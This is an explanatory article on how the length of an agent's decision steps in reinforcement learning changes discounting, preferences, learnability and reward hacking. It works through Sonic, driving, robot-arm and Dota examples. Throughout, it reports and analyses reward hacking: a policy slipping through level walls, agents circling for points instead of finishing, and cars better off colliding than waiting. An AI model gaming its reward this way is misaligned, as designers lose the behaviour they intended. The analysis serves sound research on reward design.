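# How the size of an agent's decision steps affects its goals and its reward hacking

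## Decision steps, rewards and what an agent optimises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward that scores the outcome. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have used it to build superhuman players of board and video games, and they now use it to train language models that write code and operate computers. In each of these uses, someone has to set the length of a step, which is how much time or text passes between one choice and the next.

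Step length can affect how far ahead the agent looks, which manoeuvres it can carry out and which mistakes in its reward it can exploit. Most measurements of these effects come from games and simulated control tasks. Few experiments change only the step length, so much of what people believe about this, especially for language models, is inference.

### How long is a step?

In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, for example, Sonic runs and jumps through a level seen from the side, with the end of the level to the right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned three Sonic games into a benchmark for learning algorithms. The shortest possible step in the emulator is one frame, or about a sixtieth of a second. Under the benchmark's rules, though, the agent picks a combination of buttons and the emulator holds it for four frames before the agent chooses again. This frame-skip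 of 4 gives a decision interval of about a fifteenth of a second. Nichol and colleagues took the frame-skip from common practice with Atari games and judged it "more than enough temporal resolution to play Sonic well".

One of the baseline players in the same paper, JERK (for Just Enough Retained Knowledge), uses a much longer step. It is a script with no neural network, and it ignores the screen. It heads right for 100 of the benchmark's four-frame timesteps, nearly seven seconds, with some random jumps, and then checks whether the reward has gone up. If not, it heads left for 70 timesteps. As training goes on, it replays its best sequences more often. Each choice of direction therefore covers a whole manoeuvre. A five-minute attempt at a level holds about 18,000 frames, which is 4,500 four-frame steps or 45 of JERK's runs to the right. JERK scored 1,904 on the test levels, while PPO, a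 standard deep-learning algorithm, scored 1,489 when it learned each level from scratch. Nichol and colleagues attribute the result to JERK's perfect memory and tailored exploration, so it is weak evidence that long steps themselves help.

"One step" could mean even more things for a language model that writes software. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tokens in one complete response form a turn. A turn often contains a tool call, such as a command to edit a file or run the tests. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the output, and the model then begins its next turn. A task is made up of multiple turns.

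These units don't correspond one to one. Recorded attempts produced with *WorkBorne* (2026), a method for generating practice tasks for agents, averaged 44.5 turns and 57.5 tool calls, so some turns must have contained more than one call. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild whole programs from scratch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, while GPT 5.4, on the same tasks, wrote a median of 96% of its code in a single turn.

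The word "turn" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts a user's prompt and all the work it sets off as one turn, which averages about ten actions and sometimes exceeds 100. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in its coding tool lasted around 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile passed 45 minutes in early January 2026. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of energy use by coding agents, uses a smaller unit, so its 994 prompts produced 3,738 turns. *CheckerBench* (2026) separately defines assistant turns, tool calls, interaction steps and the turn counter of its own software. The narrow sense of a turn, one complete response before the environment replies, is the useful one for comparing decisions.

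### The vocabulary, in one game

The state is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next, including Sonic's position and speed, where the enemies are, and which doors are open. The agent sees only an observation, here a 320-by-224-pixel image of the screen, which leaves out part of the state. An action is a combination of buttons. The benchmark lists 12 buttons, though Nichol and colleagues count only eight combinations as essential. A policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and training changes the policy.

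In the benchmark, Sonic earns points for moving right and loses them for moving left, on a scale that gives 9,000 for reaching the end of the level. Finishing also earns a bonus, which starts at 1,000 and shrinks steadily to zero at 4,500 timesteps. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when Sonic completes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 timesteps.

The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount on later rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the per-step discount, a number between 0 and 1, then

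$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Nichol and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for PPO, which takes 1% off a reward for each step of delay. The effective horizon, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, is then 100 steps, or just under seven seconds of play. Rewards well beyond that horizon have little weight. They acknowledge in a footnote that agents may therefore be unable to use the finishing bonus.

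All of this fits into one line of notation, the Markov decision process:

$$(S, A, T, I, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. $I$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and $R$ is the reward. $T$ describes the world one step later, but nothing in the definition says how long a step lasts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make this explicit in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, where time steps "need not refer to fixed intervals of real time". They also set an exercise about driving a car, in which the actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. The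 exercise comes without an answer, and a page earlier they call such choices of representation "more art than science".

In part of the Labyrinth Zone level, Sonic has to go left, losing points, before he can go further right. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get the score back above its earlier peak. This detour takes 300 to 450 decisions at a frame-skip of 4, and 1,200 to 1,800 if the agent decides on every frame. The agent has to work out that moving left caused the later gain, a problem called credit assignment, which gets harder as more decisions lie in between. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 per four-frame step, a gain at the end of the detour counts between 1% and 5% as much as an immediate one.

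### Reward hacking

Nichol and colleagues trained their deep-learning agents on a different reward from the benchmark's own. They rewarded the agents for each new furthest point to the right, so that backtracking carried no penalty, and they report that this raised performance considerably. Their training reward is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the measure of what the designers wanted. Here the benchmark score serves as the true reward. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not want.

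OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition built on the same benchmark, describes a policy trained with PPO that slipped through the walls of a level, which let it move further right and score more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, separates agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, and describes these categories as somewhat overlapping. The wall trick fits both, because the policy was rewarded for moving right exactly as the reward was written, and the game failed to keep Sonic out of the wall. The official score also rewards rightward movement, so calling this a hack requires an unwritten true reward, something like getting through the level the way a player would.

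Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. In plain words, two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers the expected return under the true reward. In symbols, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies under consideration, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

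$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The two Sonic rewards easily meet this condition. If $\gamma$ is 1, the return is a plain total. Suppose one policy runs to the 5,000-point mark and stands there until time runs out, while another runs to 5,100, walks back to the 1,000 mark and stops. The training reward ranks the second policy higher, by 5,100 to 5,000, but the benchmark ranks the first higher, by 5,000 to 1,000. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable. Even so, training on the proxy improved the benchmark score, presumably because the proxy gives no extra reward for walking back. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". It has still become the usual one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical while repeating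 the complaint about strictness.

A great deal depends on $\Pi$. If it contains every policy, including those that choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards escape hackability only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. If $\Pi$ is finite, a proxy that is safe in their sense, without being either identical in its ranking or empty, always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small technical condition that the original theorem left out; it excludes only degenerate cases.)

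The definition is also relative to an environment, $(S, A, T, I, \_, \gamma)$, with the reward left blank. The actions and the discount are fixed before the question of hackability arises. Suppose the Sonic agent moves from four-frame steps to single frames. $A$ now consists of button presses a sixtieth of a second long, and each step in $T$ covers a quarter as much motion. Unless someone converts it, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 now gives an effective horizon of less than two seconds. The policy set $\Pi$ also changes, because the agent can press buttons in patterns that were impossible before. If a glitch needs a one-frame tap, the four-frame agent has no policy that triggers it. The same two reward formulas can therefore be hackable at one step length and unhackable at another. The definition doesn't determine whether finer steps bring more or less hacking.

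### Four things that "granularity" can mean

Researchers use the word "granularity" for several properties of an agent and its training, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

The size of an agent's decision steps depends partly on how often it decides. An agent playing Sonic makes 15 choices a second at a frame-skip of 4, where each choice lasts four frames, and 60 at a frame-skip of 1.

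Agents also differ in how precisely they can set the size of an action. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm whose actions are the voltages on its motors. An engineer could let the controller choose among three voltages or three hundred without changing how often it chooses. In Sonic, each button is either down or up, so the agent can only vary how long it holds one, and it needs frequent decisions to make up for the missing precision.

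Agents also differ in how often they receive a reward. Sonic collects points on almost every step that moves him. At the other extreme, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that receive a single reward when the whole interaction ends. The last token gets that reward, and every earlier token gets zero.

Finally, "granularity" can refer to the unit to which the training algorithm assigns credit. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for language models, calculates how much better than average an entire attempt was and applies that number, called the advantage, to every token in the attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, points out that a single wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

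Studies often vary one kind of step while discussing another. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the agent model ROME, argues that treating each token as an action creates a mismatch between "decision granularity" and changes in the environment, because most tokens have no effect outside the model. It therefore groups tokens into chunks that end in a tool call or in the completion of the task. The model still picks its tokens one by one, so this changes the unit of credit but not how often the model chooses. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) counts one whole completion as an action, even if it mixes reasoning, a tool call and a message to another agent. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) uses three units in one set-up: an action for each turn, a training loss for each token and, under GRPO, an advantage for each attempt.

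In game experiments, raising the frame-skip makes the agent decide less often, as intended. In the usual implementation, it also sums the rewards from the skipped frames into one reward and makes each action that can receive credit last longer. Changing only the frame-skip setting therefore usually changes three of the four properties at once.

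## How a per-step discount changes which outcome the agent prefers

The discount γ applies once per decision, however long a decision lasts. Shortening the steps without changing γ makes the agent value a reward ten seconds away less, because more decisions now come before it. This can reverse the agent's preference between two outcomes, even though the rewards haven't changed.

### Converting a discount from seconds to steps

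Suppose the designers want a reward to lose a fixed share of its weight for every second of delay. Write $\gamma_{\text{sec}}$ for the factor per second and $\Delta$ for the decision interval in seconds. A reward $t$ seconds away should have the weight $\gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,t}$. The agent makes $t/\Delta$ decisions in that time, and each one multiplies the weight by the per-step discount $\gamma$, so the weight it actually uses is $\gamma^{t/\Delta}$. The two weights agree for every $t$ if

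$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,\Delta}.$$

To move from an old interval to a new one, raise the old γ to the power $\Delta_{\text{new}}/\Delta_{\text{old}}$.

Some rewards need converting too. In continuous time the return is an integral, and cutting it into steps gives

$$\int_0^\infty \gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,t}\, r(t)\,dt \;\approx\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,k\Delta}\, r(k\Delta)\,\Delta .$$

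The $\Delta$ at the end is needed when the reward is a rate, such as points in proportion to current speed. If the code gives the full rate at every decision, an agent that decides four times as often receives four times as much reward per second of driving. A one-off reward, such as a bonus for finishing, needs no $\Delta$ because it arrives only once, whatever the step length. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives the conversions for both the discount and the reward. The usual frame-skip code converts the reward by summing it over the skipped frames, but leaves γ unchanged.

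In Sonic, keeping γ at 0.99 when the frame-skip drops from 4 to 1 shortens the effective horizon from 6.7 seconds to 1.7 seconds. Keeping the longer horizon requires converting γ to $0.99^{1/4}$, about 0.9975. A reward ten seconds away, or 600 single-frame decisions, keeps 22% of its weight with the converted discount and 0.24% with the unconverted one. Tallec and colleagues write that an agent with a constant γ becomes "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps shrink.

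Some engineers instead choose the horizon first and calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) trains a controller for an engine driven by circulating detonation waves. It fixes a horizon $T_h$ in physical time and sets γ so that $1/(1-\gamma) = T_h/\Delta$. For short steps this is practically the same rule, and in the Sonic case it also gives γ = 0.9975.

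Many researchers do neither. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines ten papers that train simulated cars. Eight of them used a γ of 0.99, though for one of these the figure is its first author's best guess. These eight papers' decision intervals ranged from 33 milliseconds in a racing game to 2 seconds in a task with lane changes, so their effective horizons ranged from 3.3 to 200 seconds. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

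A half-life in clock time is easier to compare across systems. It is the delay after which a reward counts half as much, and it equals $\Delta \ln 2/(-\ln\gamma)$, or about 0.7 times the effective horizon. OpenAI (2018) used half-lives to describe OpenAI Five, its agent for the team strategy game Dota 2. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so each decision step lasts 0.133 seconds. During one training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. Calculated the same way, the longest half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, an Atari agent. If OpenAI Five had acted on every frame with the same γ of 0.9997, its half-life would have been 77 seconds.

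The longer horizons seem to have helped. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains diminished. The step length stayed at four frames, so this tests the horizon in clock time alone. It is less clear how much the last few minutes added. The original agent ended with a horizon of 840 seconds, but a second training run whose horizon stopped at 360 seconds produced an agent that beat it in more than 98% of games.

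### A loop or the finish

A longer horizon does more than improve play towards a fixed aim. It can change the aim. Suppose a spot in a Sonic level pays 1 point every 2 seconds for ever, with the first point after 2 seconds. Alternatively, Sonic can finish the level, which takes 20 seconds, pays 40 points and ends the game. Let $x = \gamma^{2/\Delta}$ be the weight that remains after 2 seconds. Then

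$$V_{\text{loop}} = x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots = \frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad V_{\text{finish}} = 40\,x^{10}.$$

At a frame-skip of 4, two seconds contain 30 decisions, so $x = 0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. The loop is worth about 2.8 and finishing the level about 2.0. At a frame-skip of 15, two seconds contain only 8 decisions, so $x \approx 0.92$. The loop is then worth 11.9 and finishing 17.9. With the same reward and the same γ, an agent that maximises its return circles forever at a frame-skip of 4 but completes the level at a frame-skip of 15.

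| Frame-skip | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | Value of the loop | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 s | 0.43 | 0.0002 | Loop |
| 4 | 6.7 s | 2.8 | 2.0 | Loop |
| 15 | 25 s | 11.9 | 17.9 | Finish |
| 60 | 100 s | 49.3 | 32.7 | Loop |

The last row shows that longer steps don't always lead the agent to finish the level. With these payoffs, the agent prefers the loop up to a frame-skip of 5, finishing from 6 to 34, and the loop again from 35 onwards. At short frame-skips, its horizon is too short for the distant 40 points to count for much. At long ones, its horizon is long enough for the loop's endless rewards to outweigh the 40 points. If the designers convert γ whenever they change the frame-skip, all four rows show the same pair of values, and the agent keeps its original preference, which could be for the loop.

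This is arithmetic about an ideal agent that can carry out either plan at any of these step lengths. A real one might never discover the finish. The structure of the problem is familiar, though. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed it in imitation learning, where a second network, the discriminator, rewards the agent for behaving like an expert. In their example the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent could instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing, which earns the opening reward twice. Let $r_1$ be the reward for the opening move and $r_g$ the reward for the move to the goal, and let stepping back earn nothing. The detour then loses to the expert's route only if

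$$r_1 < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_g .$$

At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers the expert's route only if the opening move earns less than about 2% of what the final move earns. A fully trained discriminator gives the opening move about 63% of the final move's reward, so the agent does better by dawdling. With those rewards, the agent would prefer the expert's route only if γ were below about 0.73.

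Step length can change the result of the same inequality. If each of those moves took 31 decisions instead of one, with the rewards still given once per move, the weight left after a move would be $0.99^{31}$, about 0.73, and the agent would no longer prefer the detour. Finer steps remove this loop, but in the Sonic example, going from a frame-skip of 15 to one of 4 creates a loop. The effects differ because the imitating agent is one move from its goal and gains by going there at once, while Sonic is 20 seconds away from the big reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers loops that go on indefinitely and concludes, as in the table's last row, that with γ close to 1, as it usually is in practice, the agent can prefer circling to completing the task.

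### Penalties for every step

Designers often give the agent a small penalty at each step so that it will finish sooner. If they halve the length of a step without adjusting the penalty, the agent loses twice as much reward per minute.

Even without discounting, a per-step penalty can change which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose that each decision loses the agent 0.01 points, that finishing a level takes a minute and earns 10 points, and that jumping into a pit ends the episode immediately with no penalty. At a frame-skip of 4, the agent makes 900 decisions in a minute, so finishing incurs a penalty of 9 points and earns a net 1 point, which is better than jumping. At a frame-skip of 2, it makes 1,800 decisions in the same minute, so the penalty is 18 points and finishing loses a net 8. The best policy is then to jump into the pit. Halving the penalty to 0.005 points per decision restores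 the original preference.

With these numbers, discounting makes jumping into the pit more attractive, because it shrinks a reward at the end far more than a penalty that starts immediately. Even at a frame-skip of 4, the finishing reward is 900 decisions away, so a γ of 0.99 per step reduces it to about a thousandth of a point. The charges along the way still add up to about 1 point, because most of that sum comes from the first few hundred decisions. The agent should therefore jump at a frame-skip of 4 as well.

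One of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed gives a more realistic case. A car at a junction loses 0.01 per 200-millisecond step, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it gets across. Without discounting, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 0.8 for crossing safely, −1 for standing still until the 20-second limit and −10.1 for colliding halfway, which is a sensible order. With steps of a sixtieth of a second and the same 0.01 penalty per step, the same calculation gives −1.4, −12 and −11.2. Crossing safely is still best, but colliding is now better than waiting, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to cross safely would get a higher return by driving into traffic than by standing still.

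A one-off penalty can also be too small relative to a reward given at every step. CIRL, another of the ten, rewards the car with its speed in kilometres per hour every 100 milliseconds and deducts 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car makes up the deduction in less than a fifth of a second. Halving the step without rescaling the speed reward would cut that to less than a tenth of a second, weakening the deterrent even though the penalty itself hadn't changed.

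Step length doesn't matter when the per-step reward is the only reward. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or leave and end the episode. At any step length, it should stay if the reward is +1 per step and leave if it is −1, because only the sign matters. Step length becomes important when the agent must weigh the total per-step reward against a fixed amount, such as a finishing bonus. In tasks with several ways to end an episode, excessive penalties may push the agent towards the quickest exit instead of the goal, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021).

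### Steps of uneven length

So far, every step has had the same length, but on a physical robot the length varies because computers stall and messages arrive late. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the usual formula for the return then has a flaw that is not apparent when the steps are regular.

The textbook way to approximate an integral is to cut it into strips and measure the height of each at one edge, left or right. An agent that acts at the start of an interval receives the reward at the end of it, together with the next observation. That is a measurement at the right edge. Yet the usual return gives this first reward full weight, $\gamma^0 = 1$, as if it had arrived at the moment of the decision. The discount comes from the left edge. The formula therefore multiplies two quantities taken at different times.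 De Asis and Sutton take both from the right edge instead:

$$G = \gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,\Delta_1} R_1 \Delta_1 + \gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,\Delta_1+\Delta_2} R_2 \Delta_2 + \dots$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the length of the first interval, $R_1$ is the reward at the end of it, and so on.

When all the intervals are equal, the correction multiplies the whole return by a constant, $\gamma_{\text{sec}}^{\,\Delta}$. Every policy's score shrinks in the same proportion, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the best one stays best. With uneven intervals the factor varies from one decision to the next. Take a discount of 0.25 per second, and compare a reward that arrives after 40 milliseconds with one that arrives after a full second. The corrected return gives them weights of about 0.95 and 0.25. The usual return gives both a weight of 1, so it overvalues the late reward fourfold. (Both versions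 also multiply the reward by the length of the interval.)

They first checked the two formulas as approximations, on a million random signals of each of two types. The usual formula had the larger error in every setting, and the gap closed as the discount approached 1. They then tested control on Servo Reacher, a simulated motor task with a target interval of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, random noise of about 10 milliseconds, and a 1% chance of a stall of about a second. The agents learned with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. With the learning rate tuned for each version, the corrected return never did worse than the usual one across 100 runs of 25 simulated minutes, and sometimes did significantly better. Its advantage grew with the interval.

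The correction is easy to make and the argument for it is sound, but the experiment covers only one algorithm and one simulated motor. It also uses an unusually steep discount, and the size of the benefit depends on how steep the discount is. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the usual formula misplaces only about 1% of the weight on a step of normal length. Intervals are also uneven when events rather than a clock determine the time of the next decision. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) deals with such a case and compares discounting by elapsed time with discounting once per decision.

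### Tuning first, converting second

Converting γ preserves what the agent should prefer, but the evidence is mixed on whether the agent will learn equally well.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a target with decision intervals from 4 to 64 milliseconds. They kept the physics simulation step at 2 milliseconds, so the arm itself behaved the same way at every decision interval, and they scored every agent by its undiscounted return. PPO with its usual settings learned at 16 milliseconds and failed at 4. Part of the fix was to scale the batches of experience so that each covered the same amount of clock time.

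Converting the discount was less successful. It made PPO perform worse at the shorter intervals, perhaps because a longer horizon in steps adds more decisions, and so more noise, to each estimate. Farrahi and Mahmood eventually chose to convert γ only for intervals longer than the original one. Under this rule, the agent's horizon is 1.6 seconds with 16-millisecond steps and 0.4 seconds with 4-millisecond steps. They accept the more short-sighted agent at short intervals because it learns better.

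Their results with a second algorithm, SAC, suggest another reason why converting γ can work poorly. If the starting value gives a bad horizon for the task, conversion keeps that bad horizon at every step length. The best γ for the reaching task at 16 milliseconds was about 0.851, a horizon of roughly a tenth of a second. For balancing a double pendulum at the same interval, it was 0.9987, or about 12 seconds. The usual 0.99 was far too high for reaching and too low for balancing.

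Converting γ to a new step length worked well when γ had first been tuned at the old one. On a physical robot arm, the best γ at 40-millisecond steps was about 0.923. When the steps were lengthened to 120 milliseconds, the customary 0.99 performed poorly, 0.923 did modestly better, and 0.786, which is 0.923 converted to the longer step, came close to the original performance. With 0.786, the agent's horizon in clock time was a little over half a second, almost the same as at 40 milliseconds with 0.923.

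### Is the discount part of the goal?

Many researchers would object that γ is part of the learning method, not the task. For driving, Knox and colleagues calculate returns without a discount because this is generally considered correct for tasks that end, and they regard the 0.99 in the papers as an aid to learning. Farrahi and Mahmood likewise define their problem with γ = 1 and call the discounted return a surrogate. On this view, a preference reversal results from a badly tuned training setting rather than a change in goal.

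There is good evidence that people use γ this way. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best-performing discount rose as rewards became sparser. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) trained 32 policies in one network, with discounts from 0.99 to 0.9999. At the usual four-frame step, these correspond to horizons from 6.7 seconds to 11 minutes. A controller picked among the policies by their undiscounted game scores, so it could switch away from a policy that scored poorly because its short horizon led it to neglect the end of the game.

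The objection holds when the policy that maximises the discounted return also does at least fairly well on the undiscounted return. This seems to be true of the reaching task, where a horizon of a tenth of a second gave the best undiscounted score, presumably because moving towards the target is rewarded almost immediately and looking further ahead adds little.

The discounted return fails as a proxy for the undiscounted return when the two rank policies differently. Suppose the Sonic example has a one-minute limit and a one-way drop leads to the loop, so the agent can't both loop and finish. Without a discount, the loop earns 30 points and finishing earns 40. With γ = 0.99 at a frame-skip of 4, the loop is worth 2.8 and finishing 2.0. The designers want the agent to finish, and the undiscounted reward is higher for finishing, so the discount alone makes the agent prefer the loop. These numbers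 fit the pair of inequalities in Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with the discounted return as the proxy and the undiscounted return as the true measure. However, their definition compares two reward functions under one shared γ, so this case falls just outside it.

In the version without a time limit, however, the loop's undiscounted total grows without bound, so if the designer's real goal has γ = 1, the loop is the better outcome. The fault is in the reward, and an agent with a medium horizon finishes the level only because discounting makes the loop worth less than finishing.

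Training uses the discounted return, whatever the designers call γ. Each update makes a decision more or less likely according to the discounted rewards that followed it, or an estimate of them. How γ affects the trained agent depends on the algorithm. Agent57 chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and those estimates include a discount, so γ still governs its choices after training. A policy trained with PPO contains no explicit γ and doesn't calculate returns when it acts, but it keeps the behaviors that the discounted return reinforced. If those include circling for points, it will circle even in a game that its designers score without a discount.

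The same applies when delay is measured in something other than time, often turns in the case of language-model agents. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that with γ = 0.95 per turn, one extra turn that changes nothing cuts the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards by 5%, whether that turn lasts a second or an hour.

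## How frame-skip changes what an agent can do and what it can learn

Converting the discount when the frame-skip changes keeps an agent's preferences steady, but a longer frame-skip still rules out some moves, such as tapping a button for one frame. An agent that plays perfectly should therefore never do worse by deciding on every frame. Agents that learn by trial and error, however, often do better with longer steps, and some standard algorithms fail when the steps are very short.

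### What repeating an action can cost

*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) examines both sides of this trade-off. It considers an agent that acts at every time step but observes only every $d$-th one. In principle, the agent could commit to any sequence of $d$ actions after each observation. In Sonic, the eight essential button combinations make 4,096 different four-frame sequences. Frame-skipping allows only the eight sequences that hold one combination for all four frames.

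Frame-skip creates a new decision problem in which each action is one of the original actions held for $d$ time steps. The reward for each action is the discounted sum of the $d$ rewards received while it is held, and the new discount is $\gamma^d$. This discounts future rewards at the same rate per original time step, so any difference between the two problems comes from the action sequences that frame-skip rules out, which are those that change action within a block of $d$ steps.

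To measure that difference, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ for one time step and then plays as well as possible. Let $Q^*(s,a^2)$ be the same quantity when it holds $a$ for two time steps first. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues define the price of inertia as

$$P = \max_{s,a}\left[\,Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\,\right].$$

$P$ is the most reward an agent can lose by repeating an action once when it shouldn't. Running right for one frame too many loses almost nothing on a flat stretch of a Sonic level, but at the edge of a pit it can lose Sonic a life and all the reward he would have earned with it. Because $P$ is a maximum, one such edge determines its value for the whole level. $P$ is lower where mistakes are easy to undo. If nothing in the task is random and the agent can reverse every move with another move, $P$ is at most four times the largest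 reward for a single step, however long the task lasts.

Now let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ when the agent decides at every time step, and $V^*_d(s)$ the best when it must hold each action for $d$ steps. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that

$$V^*(s) - V^*_d(s) \;\le\; P \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{d}}.$$

The proof takes the best policy for the original task and makes it hold every action for $d$ steps. Each decision then adds $d-1$ extra repetitions, which lose at most $P$ each. The first fraction adds up those losses with their discounts, and the second adds up the decisions, which come once every $d$ steps.

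With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on the loss is about $50P$ at $d=2$, $75P$ at $d=4$ and $97P$ at $d=32$, and it never passes $100P$. The first few skipped frames therefore account for most of the worst-case loss. For every $d$ from 2 upwards, there is a task in which the loss reaches the limit, so tightening the formula requires knowing more about the task. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expect ordinary tasks to lose much less. The limit treats every repetition as if it were as harmful as the worst one, but most of a Sonic level is far from any pit.

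### Why longer steps can still help

The limit above compares perfect policies, but a trained agent has only estimates of the action values. Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. Its return can then fall short of the best by up to

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

because it can make a small mistake at every decision, and the losses add up over the effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to $198\varepsilon$. If the agent holds each action for four steps, $\gamma^4 \approx 0.961$ takes the place of $\gamma$ and the limit drops to about $49\varepsilon$. The agent has roughly a quarter as many chances to go wrong.

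Combining the two results, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues limit the total loss of a trained agent to

$$P \cdot C_1(\gamma,d) \;+\; \frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma^d}\cdot C_2,$$

where $C_1$ grows with $d$, and $C_2$ depends on the task and on how poor the estimates are. The first term rises with the frame-skip and the second falls. If the price of inertia is low and the estimates are bad, the sum is likely to be smallest at some medium frame-skip. Both terms are upper limits, though, so the theorem explains how a medium frame-skip could be best without predicting which one will be.

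They first tested the idea in a small grid of squares with walls, pits and a goal. Agents lost one point for every step and more for falling into a pit, so changing the pit penalty changed the price of inertia. They set it to about 2, 10 and 55. The grid was small enough to compute the best possible return exactly, and that return fell as $d$ rose at all three values. They then trained agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, and made the estimates less precise by having random pairs of neighbouring squares share them. After 6,000 episodes, agents with $d$ above 1 got the best results, even though better policies existed at $d=1$.

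In the second task, Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm must swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The agent takes five actions per second and loses a point for each. It learned with Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning. After 8,000 episodes, $d=3$ gave the best results, and every setting from 2 to 5 beat $d=1$.

If a shorter horizon is what helps, lowering the discount factor γ should help too. It did, but less than raising the frame-skip $d$. With $d=1$, cutting γ from 1 to 0.99 reduced the agent's finishing time by 11.8 steps, to 95.6. The agent was faster still with $d=5$ and γ left at 1, and the best combination was $d=3$ with γ at 0.999. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues point out that lowering γ also redefines the long-term reward, while raising $d$ in their set-up doesn't.

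The largest gain came in simulated soccer, played on half a pitch with two attackers against a goalkeeper and one other defender. The learning agent controlled that defender and chose among four actions: mark a player, reduce the angle to the goal, go to the ball or defend the goal. It got a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the attackers hadn't scored. The defence made about 100 decisions per episode, and the attack made about eight. After 50,000 episodes of training, the agent that decided at every step was only modestly better than one that chose at random. The agent with $d=32$ did better than a defender from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup simulation competition in 2010 and 2012. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for $d=1$, so the comparison didn't favour the longer frame-skip.

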